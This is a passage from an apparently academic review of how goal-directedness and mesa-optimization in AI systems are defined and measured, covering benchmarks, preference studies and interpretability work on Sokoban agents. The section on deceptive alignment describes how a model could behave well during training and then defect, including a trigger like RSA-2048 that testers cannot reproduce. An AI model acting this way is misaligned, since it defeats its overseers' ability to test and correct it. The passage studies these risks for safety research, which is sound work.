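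The score also cannot distinguish an agent's ultimate goals from its means of reaching them. Suppose an agent can affect whether a door opens only by choosing which key to pick up. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in cases like this the agent will appear at least as goal-directed towards the key as towards the open door.

The measure also applies only to the situations in which researchers observe the agent. In the red-door mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" predict the same behaviour, so they get the same score. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment.

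Finally, a score of 0.37 nats could come from a network that searches and sometimes miscalculates, or from a simple rule with some randomness added. If both produce red 90% of the time, they get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reading a network's algorithm directly might avoid some of these problems, but they thought the techniques were not ready.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and think that researchers who look for goals inside a network must also decide what counts as one. They are partly right, because the score depends on which variables researchers choose. But two researchers who agree on the variables and the environment should calculate the same score, and they can use it to make testable predictions.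 That seems objective enough for comparing systems, though not for establishing what a system's goal really is.

### Do language models try as hard as they can?

An agent with poor eyesight might try very hard to reach the red object and still miss it half the time. MEG would give it a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore allow for ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

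GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks involve blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. With four blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the tallest two average 17 cm. A model that could always identify the tallest two but built towers averaging 16.5 cm would score (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

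To estimate full ability, Everitt and colleagues separately had each model measure the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices by a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. They handled three other tasks in a similar way. In the first, the model knew the heights and had to say how to split the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions failed at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. In the third, it also had to measure the blocks.

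The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. These two seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the gap was small and could be due to chance.

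The models failed mainly by measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built suboptimal towers without taking any more.

One possible explanation for this shortfall is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain the shortfall. Encouragement helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement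 it stayed well below its estimated ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, except for the Gemini models, in a test in which a tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. But all the tasks involve stacking blocks, and the method assumes that a model works out how the small tasks combine into the large one. On three of the four tasks, Everitt and colleagues had to hint to the models that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best.

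These results count against describing most of the models as maximizing the height of a tower or any other goal in their instructions. The models might still be maximizing some other utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If a utility function gives enough weight to finishing promptly, a model that maximizes it will stop measuring early.

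All eight models have since had successors, so these scores are a poor guide to current ones. The 2026 maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues is related but doesn't repeat the test, since either poor navigation or lack of effort would lower a model's results there. The researchers also warn that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence about a system's goals as the system becomes more capable, since the system might be helpful only because that serves some other objective.

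### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Everitt and colleagues gave the models a goal, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what models prefer when they haven't been given one. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, and told each model to say which it preferred by answering only "A" or "B".

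Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often each one won. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² that allows for inconsistency. The predicted probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When the fitted utilities correctly predict choices that went into a separate test set, the preferences come close to a single ranking.

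They predicted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. If a model settled each pair by flipping a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

This shows only that the models rank outcomes consistently. Expected utility also requires that the utility of a gamble equal the average utility of its results, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues included gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and events whose probabilities the model had to estimate, such as which party would win an election. The gap between a gamble's utility and this weighted average shrank as models became more capable, but it didn't disappear.

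They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is some evidence that the rankings carry over from multiple-choice questions to free answers. In a sizeable share of answers, though, the models named an option they had ranked lower, and they only ever had to say what they would do.

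The evidence from Mazeika and colleagues supports the claim that the larger models answer questions about outcomes much as an expected-utility maximizer would. They conclude more broadly that value systems have emerged in these models and increasingly guide their decisions. They treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes also has complete preferences, as Thornley said of the rock. Because a model had to answer "A" or "B", it couldn't report having no preference. To find a preferential gap, the experimenters would have to improve one option slightly and see whether that settled the choice.

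Researchers offered models $1,000 immediately or a different amount after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Larger models tended to fit this pattern better. For example, if a payment n months away is worth its amount divided by 1 + n, then $1,500 in a month is worth $750, so the model takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further off, the $1,500 is worth about $107 and the $1,000 about $77, so the model prefers to wait for the $1,500. A year later, if it still discounts in the same way, it will switch to the $1,000. No fixed utility function over dated payments fits both choices, even though the model's answers on any one day may be consistent.

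### Does the wording matter?

An expected-utility maximizer that understands its options should choose the same outcome however someone describes it. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether language models do this in surveys about cultural values. Researchers had used such surveys to decide which culture a model's values most resemble. The paper tested whether the result was stable when the survey's design changed, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicted agreement on others, and whether prompts could reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

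Khan and colleagues found that the models' preferences shifted with the wording and the answer format. They concluded that researchers who rely on such surveys need to check systematically whether their results hold when these change.

Mazeika and colleagues' questions differ from these surveys, so the instability doesn't show that the fitted utilities are wrong. They also took precautions, such as asking each question with the options in both orders. If a model always answers "A", it picks each option half the time, and the calculation correctly registers no preference between them.

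However, a model's choices averaged over several wordings can fit a utility function even when its behaviour in a given conversation doesn't. Suppose a model chooses x over y every time under one wording and only 20% of the time under another. The average is 60% for x, which may fit a consistent ranking with x above y. But someone who uses that ranking to predict the model's answer to the second wording will usually be wrong.

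Mazeika and colleagues report a similar mismatch. They had GPT-4o choose between different numbers of lives saved or lost in different countries, and calculated from its choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They say the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. They interpret the calculated exchange rate as the model's hidden value. But the model may instead have no single value for a life, and give different answers to different questions.

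One could keep the utility-maximizer label here too by treating two wordings of the same outcome as two different outcomes, but the label would then fit any pattern of answers.

Mazeika and colleagues studied 23 models from early 2025 or before and found that the larger ones had more consistent preferences. This gives some reason to expect greater consistency in later models, but the study didn't test them. A convincing repetition on current models would include new wordings, a "no preference" answer and choices with real consequences for the task the model is working on.

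### Systematic and random errors

A model that fails a task may go wrong in the same way each time or in a different way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers spread around their average. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a mean squared error of 4, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same mean squared error, but all from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

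A system that consistently pursues the wrong objective should make errors with a large bias, while failures that come mostly from variance would be more like industrial accidents. *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that, in a synthetic environment, variance comes to dominate the error as models get larger. The paper's title refers to a theory Sohl-Dickstein put forward in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal.

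This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more consistent, because variance can fall while its share of the error rises. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The larger model's answers vary less, but variance accounts for 2/3 of its error, compared with 4/13 for the small model, because squared bias shrinks proportionally more than variance. The two papers also measure different things, since Mazeika and colleagues studied preferences, while the questions in the other paper have right answers.

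The same effect appears when an agent has just two options. Suppose its developers want it to choose a blue door, and it chooses a red key 90% of the time. Counting the door as 1 and the key as 0, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, so variance accounts for a tenth of the error. If further training makes the agent choose the key only 10% of the time, the squared bias falls to 0.01 and the variance is still 0.09. Variance now accounts for nine tenths of the error, although the agent does what its developers want much more reliably.

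A high share of variance is therefore evidence against the idea that a system fails by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. It isn't evidence that the system has no goal, since the improved agent in this example chooses the door nine times out of ten. A large bias also doesn't show that a system has a goal of its own. A model that has learned a false date for a battle will give the same wrong answer every time, and its mistake about the date is enough to explain this.

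## Mesa-optimizer: the definition and what it assumes

A system that fails the same way every time may be competently pursuing something its developers didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues proposed that this could happen if training produces a network that runs its own search, using an objective that no programmer chose.

The idea is older than the paper. The wiki entry *Mesa-Optimization* on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, mentions a similar idea in a 2003 mailing-list post by Wei Dai and lists "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemon" as earlier names. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace "optimization daemon" because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the network sound too much like a person. They stress that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself when it runs an optimization algorithm, not a subagent that has appeared inside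 it.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" modeled the name "mesa-optimizer" on "meta-optimizer". A meta-optimizer works one level above an ordinary optimizer, for example by tuning the settings of gradient descent. The paper gives "mesa" as Greek for "below", so a mesa-optimizer is one level below. A mesa-optimizer can appear without anyone intending to build it, on any task where a network that searches happens to score well.

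### Four objectives that can come apart

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, what it was optimized for, from its goal, what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Every trained network has a purpose, because gradient descent selected it by some criterion, but it may have no goal, just as a bottle cap has none. Humans have goals that differ from what evolution selected them for, since people can decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this comparison with evolution an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

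Its vocabulary distinguishes four things that people might call the system's objective:

| Term | Meaning | In the red-door maze |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the programmers want | Get to the door |
| Base objective | The criterion by which training selects among networks | A reward of 1 for reaching a door |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion the network's own search uses, if it runs one | Doors, redness or something else |
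| Behavioral objective | The objective the system appears to pursue | Doors and redness fit equally well until a maze separates them |

The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match the intended goal. For example, the engineers may want the agent to leave the maze, but their code rewards touching the door. An agent that touches the door and stays put satisfies the base objective without doing what the engineers want. The inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. For example, the code might correctly reward leaving the maze while the agent searches for red things.

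Inner alignment, as first defined, applies only to networks that have a mesa-objective. If a network reaches red objects by rules of thumb, its engineers have the same trouble with blue doors, but that isn't an inner alignment failure.

A system can have a behavioral objective without performing search. Hubinger and colleagues define this objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from behavior, would recover. Even a brick has one under Shah's recipe. Hubinger and colleagues consider such objectives uninteresting but think an optimizer is more likely to have a meaningful one.

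Hubinger gave a less trivial example in his AXRP interview. OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level and looked as though it was trying to win. He guessed that it was mostly a collection of heuristics with no coherent stored objective, and that it played to win because gradient descent had kept the heuristics that won.

Filan, the interviewer, tested the definition with a badly written maze program. The variable "my_utility" holds the length of a path, and "my_maximizer" holds a function that minimizes. The program therefore finds the shortest path, although its variable names suggest that it searches for the longest. Hubinger answered that the mesa-objective is the negative of what the names suggest. Someone who finds what looks like a stored objective in a network therefore has to check how the rest of the network uses it.

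### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues thought that for many systems in 2019 it made sense for training, rather than the trained network, to do most of the searching for good actions, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. They expected this to change in more varied environments and explained why with a toy model.

Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization power, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. It costs f(x) bits to produce a network that can supply x bits through its own search, and training spreads whatever is left evenly over the N situations. The total for each situation is

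(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

The x isn't divided by N because the network runs its search afresh on whichever situation it meets. To see the effect, take P = 1,000 and an invented cost of f(x) = 10x²:

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation, with search | Bits per situation, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 situations, search hardly helps. With 200, it is best to spend everything on search.

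The paper acknowledges that its model makes many questionable assumptions. The most important is probably that every situation needs its own policy. A single rule can work in many situations. For example, "follow the wall" works in many mazes, and training only has to find it once. More varied situations favour search only when no single rule does well across them.

Another argument is that a general method for finding a path through any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. If training favours simple networks, it might therefore produce a network that uses search and can solve all mazes, even though the network was trained in only one.

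Other features of the network and its training could make search more or less likely. A penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance, so training might never reach a network that searches well. Memory for intermediate results would make search more likely, as would a larger network. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a system that has to predict people might learn to reason about how they pursue goals, then use the same reasoning to pursue goals of its own.

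These are reasons to expect search, but the paper deliberately offers no observed cases. It says mesa-optimization will probably occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Two years later, Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that he had no idea how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers, though he guessed that most weren't.

### Why the objective might be the wrong one

Hubinger and colleagues describe training a mesa-optimizer as one optimization inside another:

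θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy. The network picks the policy that does best by its mesa-objective, O_mesa, and training picks the weights whose policy does best by the base objective. So training evaluates O_mesa only indirectly, through the policy. The formula assumes that the network finds the best policy for its mesa-objective, which a real network might not do.

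A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective in all sorts of situations, and pseudo-aligned if they agree on the training data but not everywhere. The paper illustrates pseudo-alignment with cleaning robots that all do well in training:

- One robot's objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Given the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep again.
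- Another's is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor until it finds a potted plant full of soil.
- A third robot's objective is to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans only because it wrongly believes that this destroys the dirt.

The last robot behaves well only because it is mistaken about physics. It would become less useful if it learned more, so better training in how the world works could make its behaviour worse.

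More informative training data may not determine which objective a network acquires. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the light. A network that pursues light and one that pursues button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The delay before the reward shows that the reward is for the light, but because both networks act the same way, training gives no advantage to the one that pursues light.

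Proxies can also save computation. If humans cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain.

Hubinger and colleagues expect most mesa-optimizers that do well in training to be pseudo-aligned, since many more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data. The count alone is weak evidence, because training may be far more likely to produce some of those objectives than others. Their better argument is that some proxies will be simpler than the base objective. That would make training more likely to produce a proxy, provided that the objectives we would call simple are also the ones gradient descent finds easily.

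### Behaving well until training ends

More varied training may not solve the problem. A proxy will eventually lead to a bad score somewhere, so a network that scores well everywhere must contain a lot of information about the base objective. But that information could be part of its model of the world while its own objective remains something else. If such a network can work out that training will change it when it scores badly, it has a reason to score well whatever its objective is. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

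"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent in a three-by-three grid that runs for five episodes, of which only the first two are training. The base objective is to get to corner A. The agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible, and it knows the rules. If it goes to B during training, it will be changed into an agent that always goes to A. It therefore reaches B only once if it goes there straight away, but three times if it goes to A in both training episodes and to B afterwards. Under these rules, deception gets the agent to B more often whenever more than one episode follows training.

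Choosing at random can get the agent more visits even if it can't tell which episode it is in. Going to B every time yields one visit. Going to B with probability 5/9 each time yields about 1.13 visits on average, the most possible under these rules (the paper gives this probability as about 0.61).

According to Hubinger and colleagues, deceptive alignment requires three things:

- The network's objective must extend across changes to its weights. Otherwise it has no stake in what later versions of it do.
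- It must have some model of the base objective and of the fact that training selects for it.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end, because training stops or because of something it does itself.

They discuss whether each is possible and whether it is likely. They find it unclear when training would favour an objective that extends across updates, but think it is most plausible when the task itself requires planning from one episode to the next.

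A deceptive system would be hard to catch in testing because it would look for signs that training had ended. Hubinger illustrated this on AXRP with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A system could behave well until it saw those primes. It could check them by multiplying, but its developers can't currently find them to use in a test. He didn't offer this as a realistic case, but it shows that a system may only need to recognise a situation that its testers would have to create.

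If deception worked perfectly, the agent's outputs would no longer reveal its objective, so further training would have little effect on that objective. But watching for a chance to defect takes computation that an honest network could use for the task. Hubinger and colleagues don't know how much computation this would take, and say that their analysis of whether training would favor the deceptive or the honest network is speculative.

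### The argument in premises

Put together, the risk argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training advanced systems on varied tasks will produce some networks that run an internal search.
2. The search picks outputs by an objective stored in the network.
3. Because of the search, the network's behaviour consistently serves that objective, including in new situations.
4. Training grades outputs, and different objectives can produce the same outputs in training, so the stored objective may differ from the base objective.
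5. Where they differ, the network will use its skills to achieve something that its developers didn't train it to achieve.
6. A network that also meets the three conditions for deception will behave well until it no longer has to.
7. If such a network is powerful enough, people may be unable to correct it before it does catastrophic harm.

Premise 2 is true by definition for the networks described in premise 1. On premise 1, Hubinger and colleagues say the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers are very poorly understood. Premise 3 is the assumption that search leads to a coherent objective. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but expect it to need further examination.

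A network could use search without behaving coherently. It might search for routes to red objects in small mazes and for routes to green balls in large ones, or it might use search for one part of its task and rules of thumb for the rest. Each search would have a criterion, but no single objective would predict the network's behavior. OpenAI Five, if Hubinger guessed right, is an example of the opposite, a network that behaves coherently with little or no search.

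In the paper's conclusion, Hubinger and colleagues call their work "still only speculative". They say that inner alignment is not a concern if advanced systems are very unlikely to become mesa-optimizers and nobody builds one on purpose. This follows from their definition of inner alignment, but it doesn't imply that a network without search will pursue what its developers intended.

### Do humans fit the definition?

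Matthew Barnett made this point in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), using a maze game he had built with keys and chests. In the game, going to the nearest key is a good proxy for getting the reward. Barnett argued that a simple network could do this without search by following the wall until it sees a key and then moving towards it. The network would select only at the end, when it outputs the highest-scoring move. It could go on collecting keys where its developers wanted something else, but it would not meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer.

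Barnett also argued that humans, who are supposed to be the standard example, don't meet the definition. He thought people usually consider at most three or four alternatives and rely mostly on heuristics, and he saw little reason to believe that the brain compares the alternatives against an explicit objective. He preferred to talk about "malign generalization", in which a system trained on one objective later produces something so bad that its developers would rather it had failed completely.

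A commenter objected that the 9/11 attackers must have searched through possible plans. Barnett granted that people sometimes do this, but said he meant ordinary activity such as walking around, looking for food and working at a job. When asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without a mesa-optimizer, he admitted that he hadn't argued the point adequately. He argued instead that danger doesn't require a mesa-optimizer, because humans are dangerous and aren't mesa-optimizers, but this won't persuade anyone who disagrees with him about humans.

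Hubinger disagrees. He told AXRP that it would be impractical for anyone to run a search before every muscle movement, but that people clearly do search at least sometimes, including when they revise their heuristics. He counts humans as mesa-optimizers, though not central examples, and warns against relying too much on the human example.

Another commenter on Barnett's essay used three prisoners to argue that part-time search is enough. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol reads and socialises, and would leave only if she found a door open. Bob is psychologically much more like Carol and lives as she does for 23 hours a day, but he spends the remaining hour gathering information and planning his escape. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If the layers fail independently, all five fail together one time in 100,000, so Carol will almost certainly stay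 inside. But Bob, like Alice, can look for a way to make all five fail at once.

The analogy answers the objection about humans well, because a system can sometimes plan dangerously without searching all the time or having one utility function that explains everything it does. The analogy doesn't answer the objection about the key-collecting network, which never plans. Bob would also be hard to find with the method that the 2019 definition suggests, which is to read a network's objective from its weights and check it. A further commenter noted that this method might not work on a system that only sometimes optimizes.

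### Two claims inside one word

Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, was sympathetic to Barnett. He wrote in the comments on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that talk of mesa-optimization combines two claims. The first, which he labelled "Optimisers", is that optimization is a good description of agents, and he was happy to drop it. The second, "Mesa≠Base", is that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward it trained on, whatever the right account of goals turns out to be. He considered the second claim the main one and regretted that the term had mixed it with the first.

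Barnett replied that until researchers understand such systems better, they should describe the failure without a theory of its cause. A wrong theory could lead them to look for a stored objective that isn't there. Mikulik accepted the principle but disagreed about which terms it ruled out. He thought "optimizer" assumed too much but "goal" didn't, because even someone who takes the intentional stance can distinguish a system's goal from the criterion that selected it.

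A commenter in the same discussion described three levels of worry. The most general is that a system behaves badly in new situations in some arbitrary way. The next is that its bad behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal other than the one it was trained on. The most specific is that it contains an explicit search, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function. The commenter found that most readers of the paper worried about the most specific level, and wanted them to worry about the middle one. Mikulik agreed, and admitted that he usually meant the middle one when he said "mesa-optimiser", although the term's strict definition is narrower.

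Hubinger gave search more weight. He thought all the models he was most worried about would search internally in some meaningful sense, at least as much as humans do, but said he was "definitely uncertain about that". He added that it could be good news if he was right, because researchers might be able to separate a model's search from its objective. Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense, though he expected Barnett's problem to affect them. By 2021 Hubinger was also saying on AXRP that the definition doesn't necessarily cover every model he and his co-authors were concerned about.

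### Learning without search

Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* that the 2019 definition left out powerful controllers. In 2020 he applied this to trained networks, distinguishing mesa-searchers, which look through options and choose one, from mesa-controllers, which steer towards a target without such a search. He saw the appeal of a definition based on search, because a searcher can model the world, including its own training, and plan accordingly, and because searchers may be easier to study mathematically. But he thought researchers might solve the problem for searchers and still face it in practice because of controllers.

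Demski was responding to reports of networks that keep getting better at a task after training ends and their weights are frozen, while their memory of recent events continues to change. Some people took this as evidence of mesa-optimization. A sceptic answered that such a network might only be following a rule such as "usually pick the image that has recently brought the most reward", without comparing plans.

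Demski used weather prediction to show how hard it is to say when a trained network is itself learning. A network that has learned that rain always lasts two days will predict a second wet day after the first. If longer wet spells make further rain more likely, its predictions will improve with each wet day. If the patterns themselves keep changing, a network that predicts well has to detect the current pattern and adapt to it. At some point this amounts to a general method of learning, though the network still needn't contain anything with a goal.

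One reply was that any competent policy uses its observations to choose its actions, just as a program that plays Pong responds to the position of the ball. Demski largely accepted this and came to regard the evidence as weak. He cared more about how general the learning is. A network that can learn new tasks on the fly is less tightly constrained by its training than one that only recognises which familiar task it faces, so it has more room to competently pursue something unintended. That is a reason to watch for general learning whether or not anyone finds a search.

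### Taking out "search"

If we delete "search" from the seven premises, premise 4 holds up best, because it is about training. Training scores a network's behavior, so it can't distinguish between two networks that behave the same way for different reasons, whether or not either contains a search. Mikulik wanted to keep this part.

Premises 1 to 3 have to be replaced by a claim about behaviour, that training can produce networks whose actions make sense as the competent pursuit of a goal. The toy model and the argument from simplicity don't support this claim, because both are arguments for search, but observation can. The agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level are a small example, which people could recognise without looking inside the networks.

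A weaker form of premise 5 is still defensible. If a network computes its actions from a stored objective, we have a reason to expect it to pursue that objective in untested situations, whereas if we have only inferred a goal from its behaviour, we are extrapolating from the tests. Barnett's key-collector might appear to seek keys in every walled maze but wander aimlessly in an open field. The catastrophe in premise 7 requires a system whose skills generalise far better than that, and search is one way, though perhaps not the only one, to produce such skills.

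Premise 6 depends on search the most. To behave well in order to escape correction, a network has to compare the consequences of misbehaving now with those of waiting, and choose by its own objective. A network that does no planning could still behave well in training and badly afterwards, for instance because it responds to something that appears only after training, but escaping correction wouldn't be its reason for behaving well. Trial and error is unlikely to teach a network to wait, because the benefit comes only after training has stopped, and Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a network could discover through exploration that the threat of modification can disappear. So deceptive alignment needs at least a little internal search, even if the system, like Bob, spends most of its time on other things.

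## Evidence of search inside trained networks

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues could not point to a network that had learned to search without anyone building the search in. Researchers have since looked for one by examining what networks compute on the way to a decision. Four findings would be evidence of internal search:

- The network represents future steps, so researchers can read from its intermediate numbers what it will do several moves later.
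- Those representations influence its choice. When researchers edit them, the network's behaviour changes in the way the edit predicts.
- The network compares several candidates by a single score and picks the best.
- More computation leads to better choices.

Only the comparison of candidates is part of the 2019 definition. A network could represent its next ten moves and act on them without comparing them with any alternative. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes having a plan, a sequence of future actions, from searching for one. The other three findings are indirect evidence. For example, a lookup table gives the same move however long it runs, so a network that improves with more running time must be doing some computation beyond lookup.

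### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, without giving it a model of the game or a planning routine. The network is recurrent, so it carries numbers over from one move to the next. The most successful version runs three layers three times before each move. Guez and colleagues judged it by its behaviour alone. It solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, and its performance fell by only 3.5% when they gave it seven boxes instead of the four it had trained with. They also made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more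 computation but no new information. This improved its results on a harder set of levels by about 5%.

The improvement is good evidence that the network works out its moves over time, but extra time can help even if the network never compares alternatives. Much of its computation passes information only between nearby squares, so it may need several rounds to work out even a single route from a box to a distant target.

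*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network of the same design. Each of its layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained some probes to predict from those numbers which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off that square, and others to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both kinds did far better than probes that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Holding the agent still for five steps made the routes better predictions of its later actions.

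To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels for each kind of route. Each level could be finished by a short route or a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. They edited the agent's activations so that squares on the short route represented "never" and the first square of the long route represented "go this way". An edit succeeded if the agent then finished the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes.

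| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, control | Box's route | Box's route, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the agent has plans and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent first plans a simple route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. The agent could be comparing two routes or repairing one.

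Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found similar plans. Their best probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. They used it to try to redirect boxes on hard levels from a standard collection instead of handmade ones, and changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. But they found no sign that the network held two plans at once, and they could not find a number that represented a plan's value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

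The agent also apparently learned in training to give up some reward for more time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments outside them. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

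A year later, several of the same researchers reached a different conclusion about search by reading the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, which are grids of numbers laid out like the board, hold parts of the plan. A high number on a square means that a box there will go right in one channel and down in another. When they wiped what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the network's success rate dropped by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 chosen at random from the 59 lowered it by 41.3%.

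The weights also show how the network builds a route:

1. It marks squares beside the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends the marked paths a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prefers to continue in a straight line.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last stretch so that another path can form.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

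Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed parts of this account by intervening on the network. When they turned the negative numbers at a wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the weights through which rival directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. Strengthening the weights that extend paths let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Four other separately trained networks contained the same kinds of path-extending and suppressing weights.

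The 2025 paper concludes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. This network is a strong candidate, since it holds rival routes at once and picks between them by their strength. But strength is an odd score to use, because it does not reflect a path's length, even though training deducted 0.1 for every step and a shorter route therefore earns more. Short routes usually win because their two halves meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The competition also happens separately at each square, with some built-in bias between directions, so the network doesn't seem to calculate and compare totals for complete routes.

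Whether that satisfies the 2019 definition depends on how explicit an objective has to be. The closest thing to a stored objective here is the channels that mark the targets, together with the weights that extend paths from them. Researchers could test this reading by marking a false target in those channels and checking whether the network plans a route to it. If it did, they could be more confident that they had found the search's objective.

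### Looking ahead in chess

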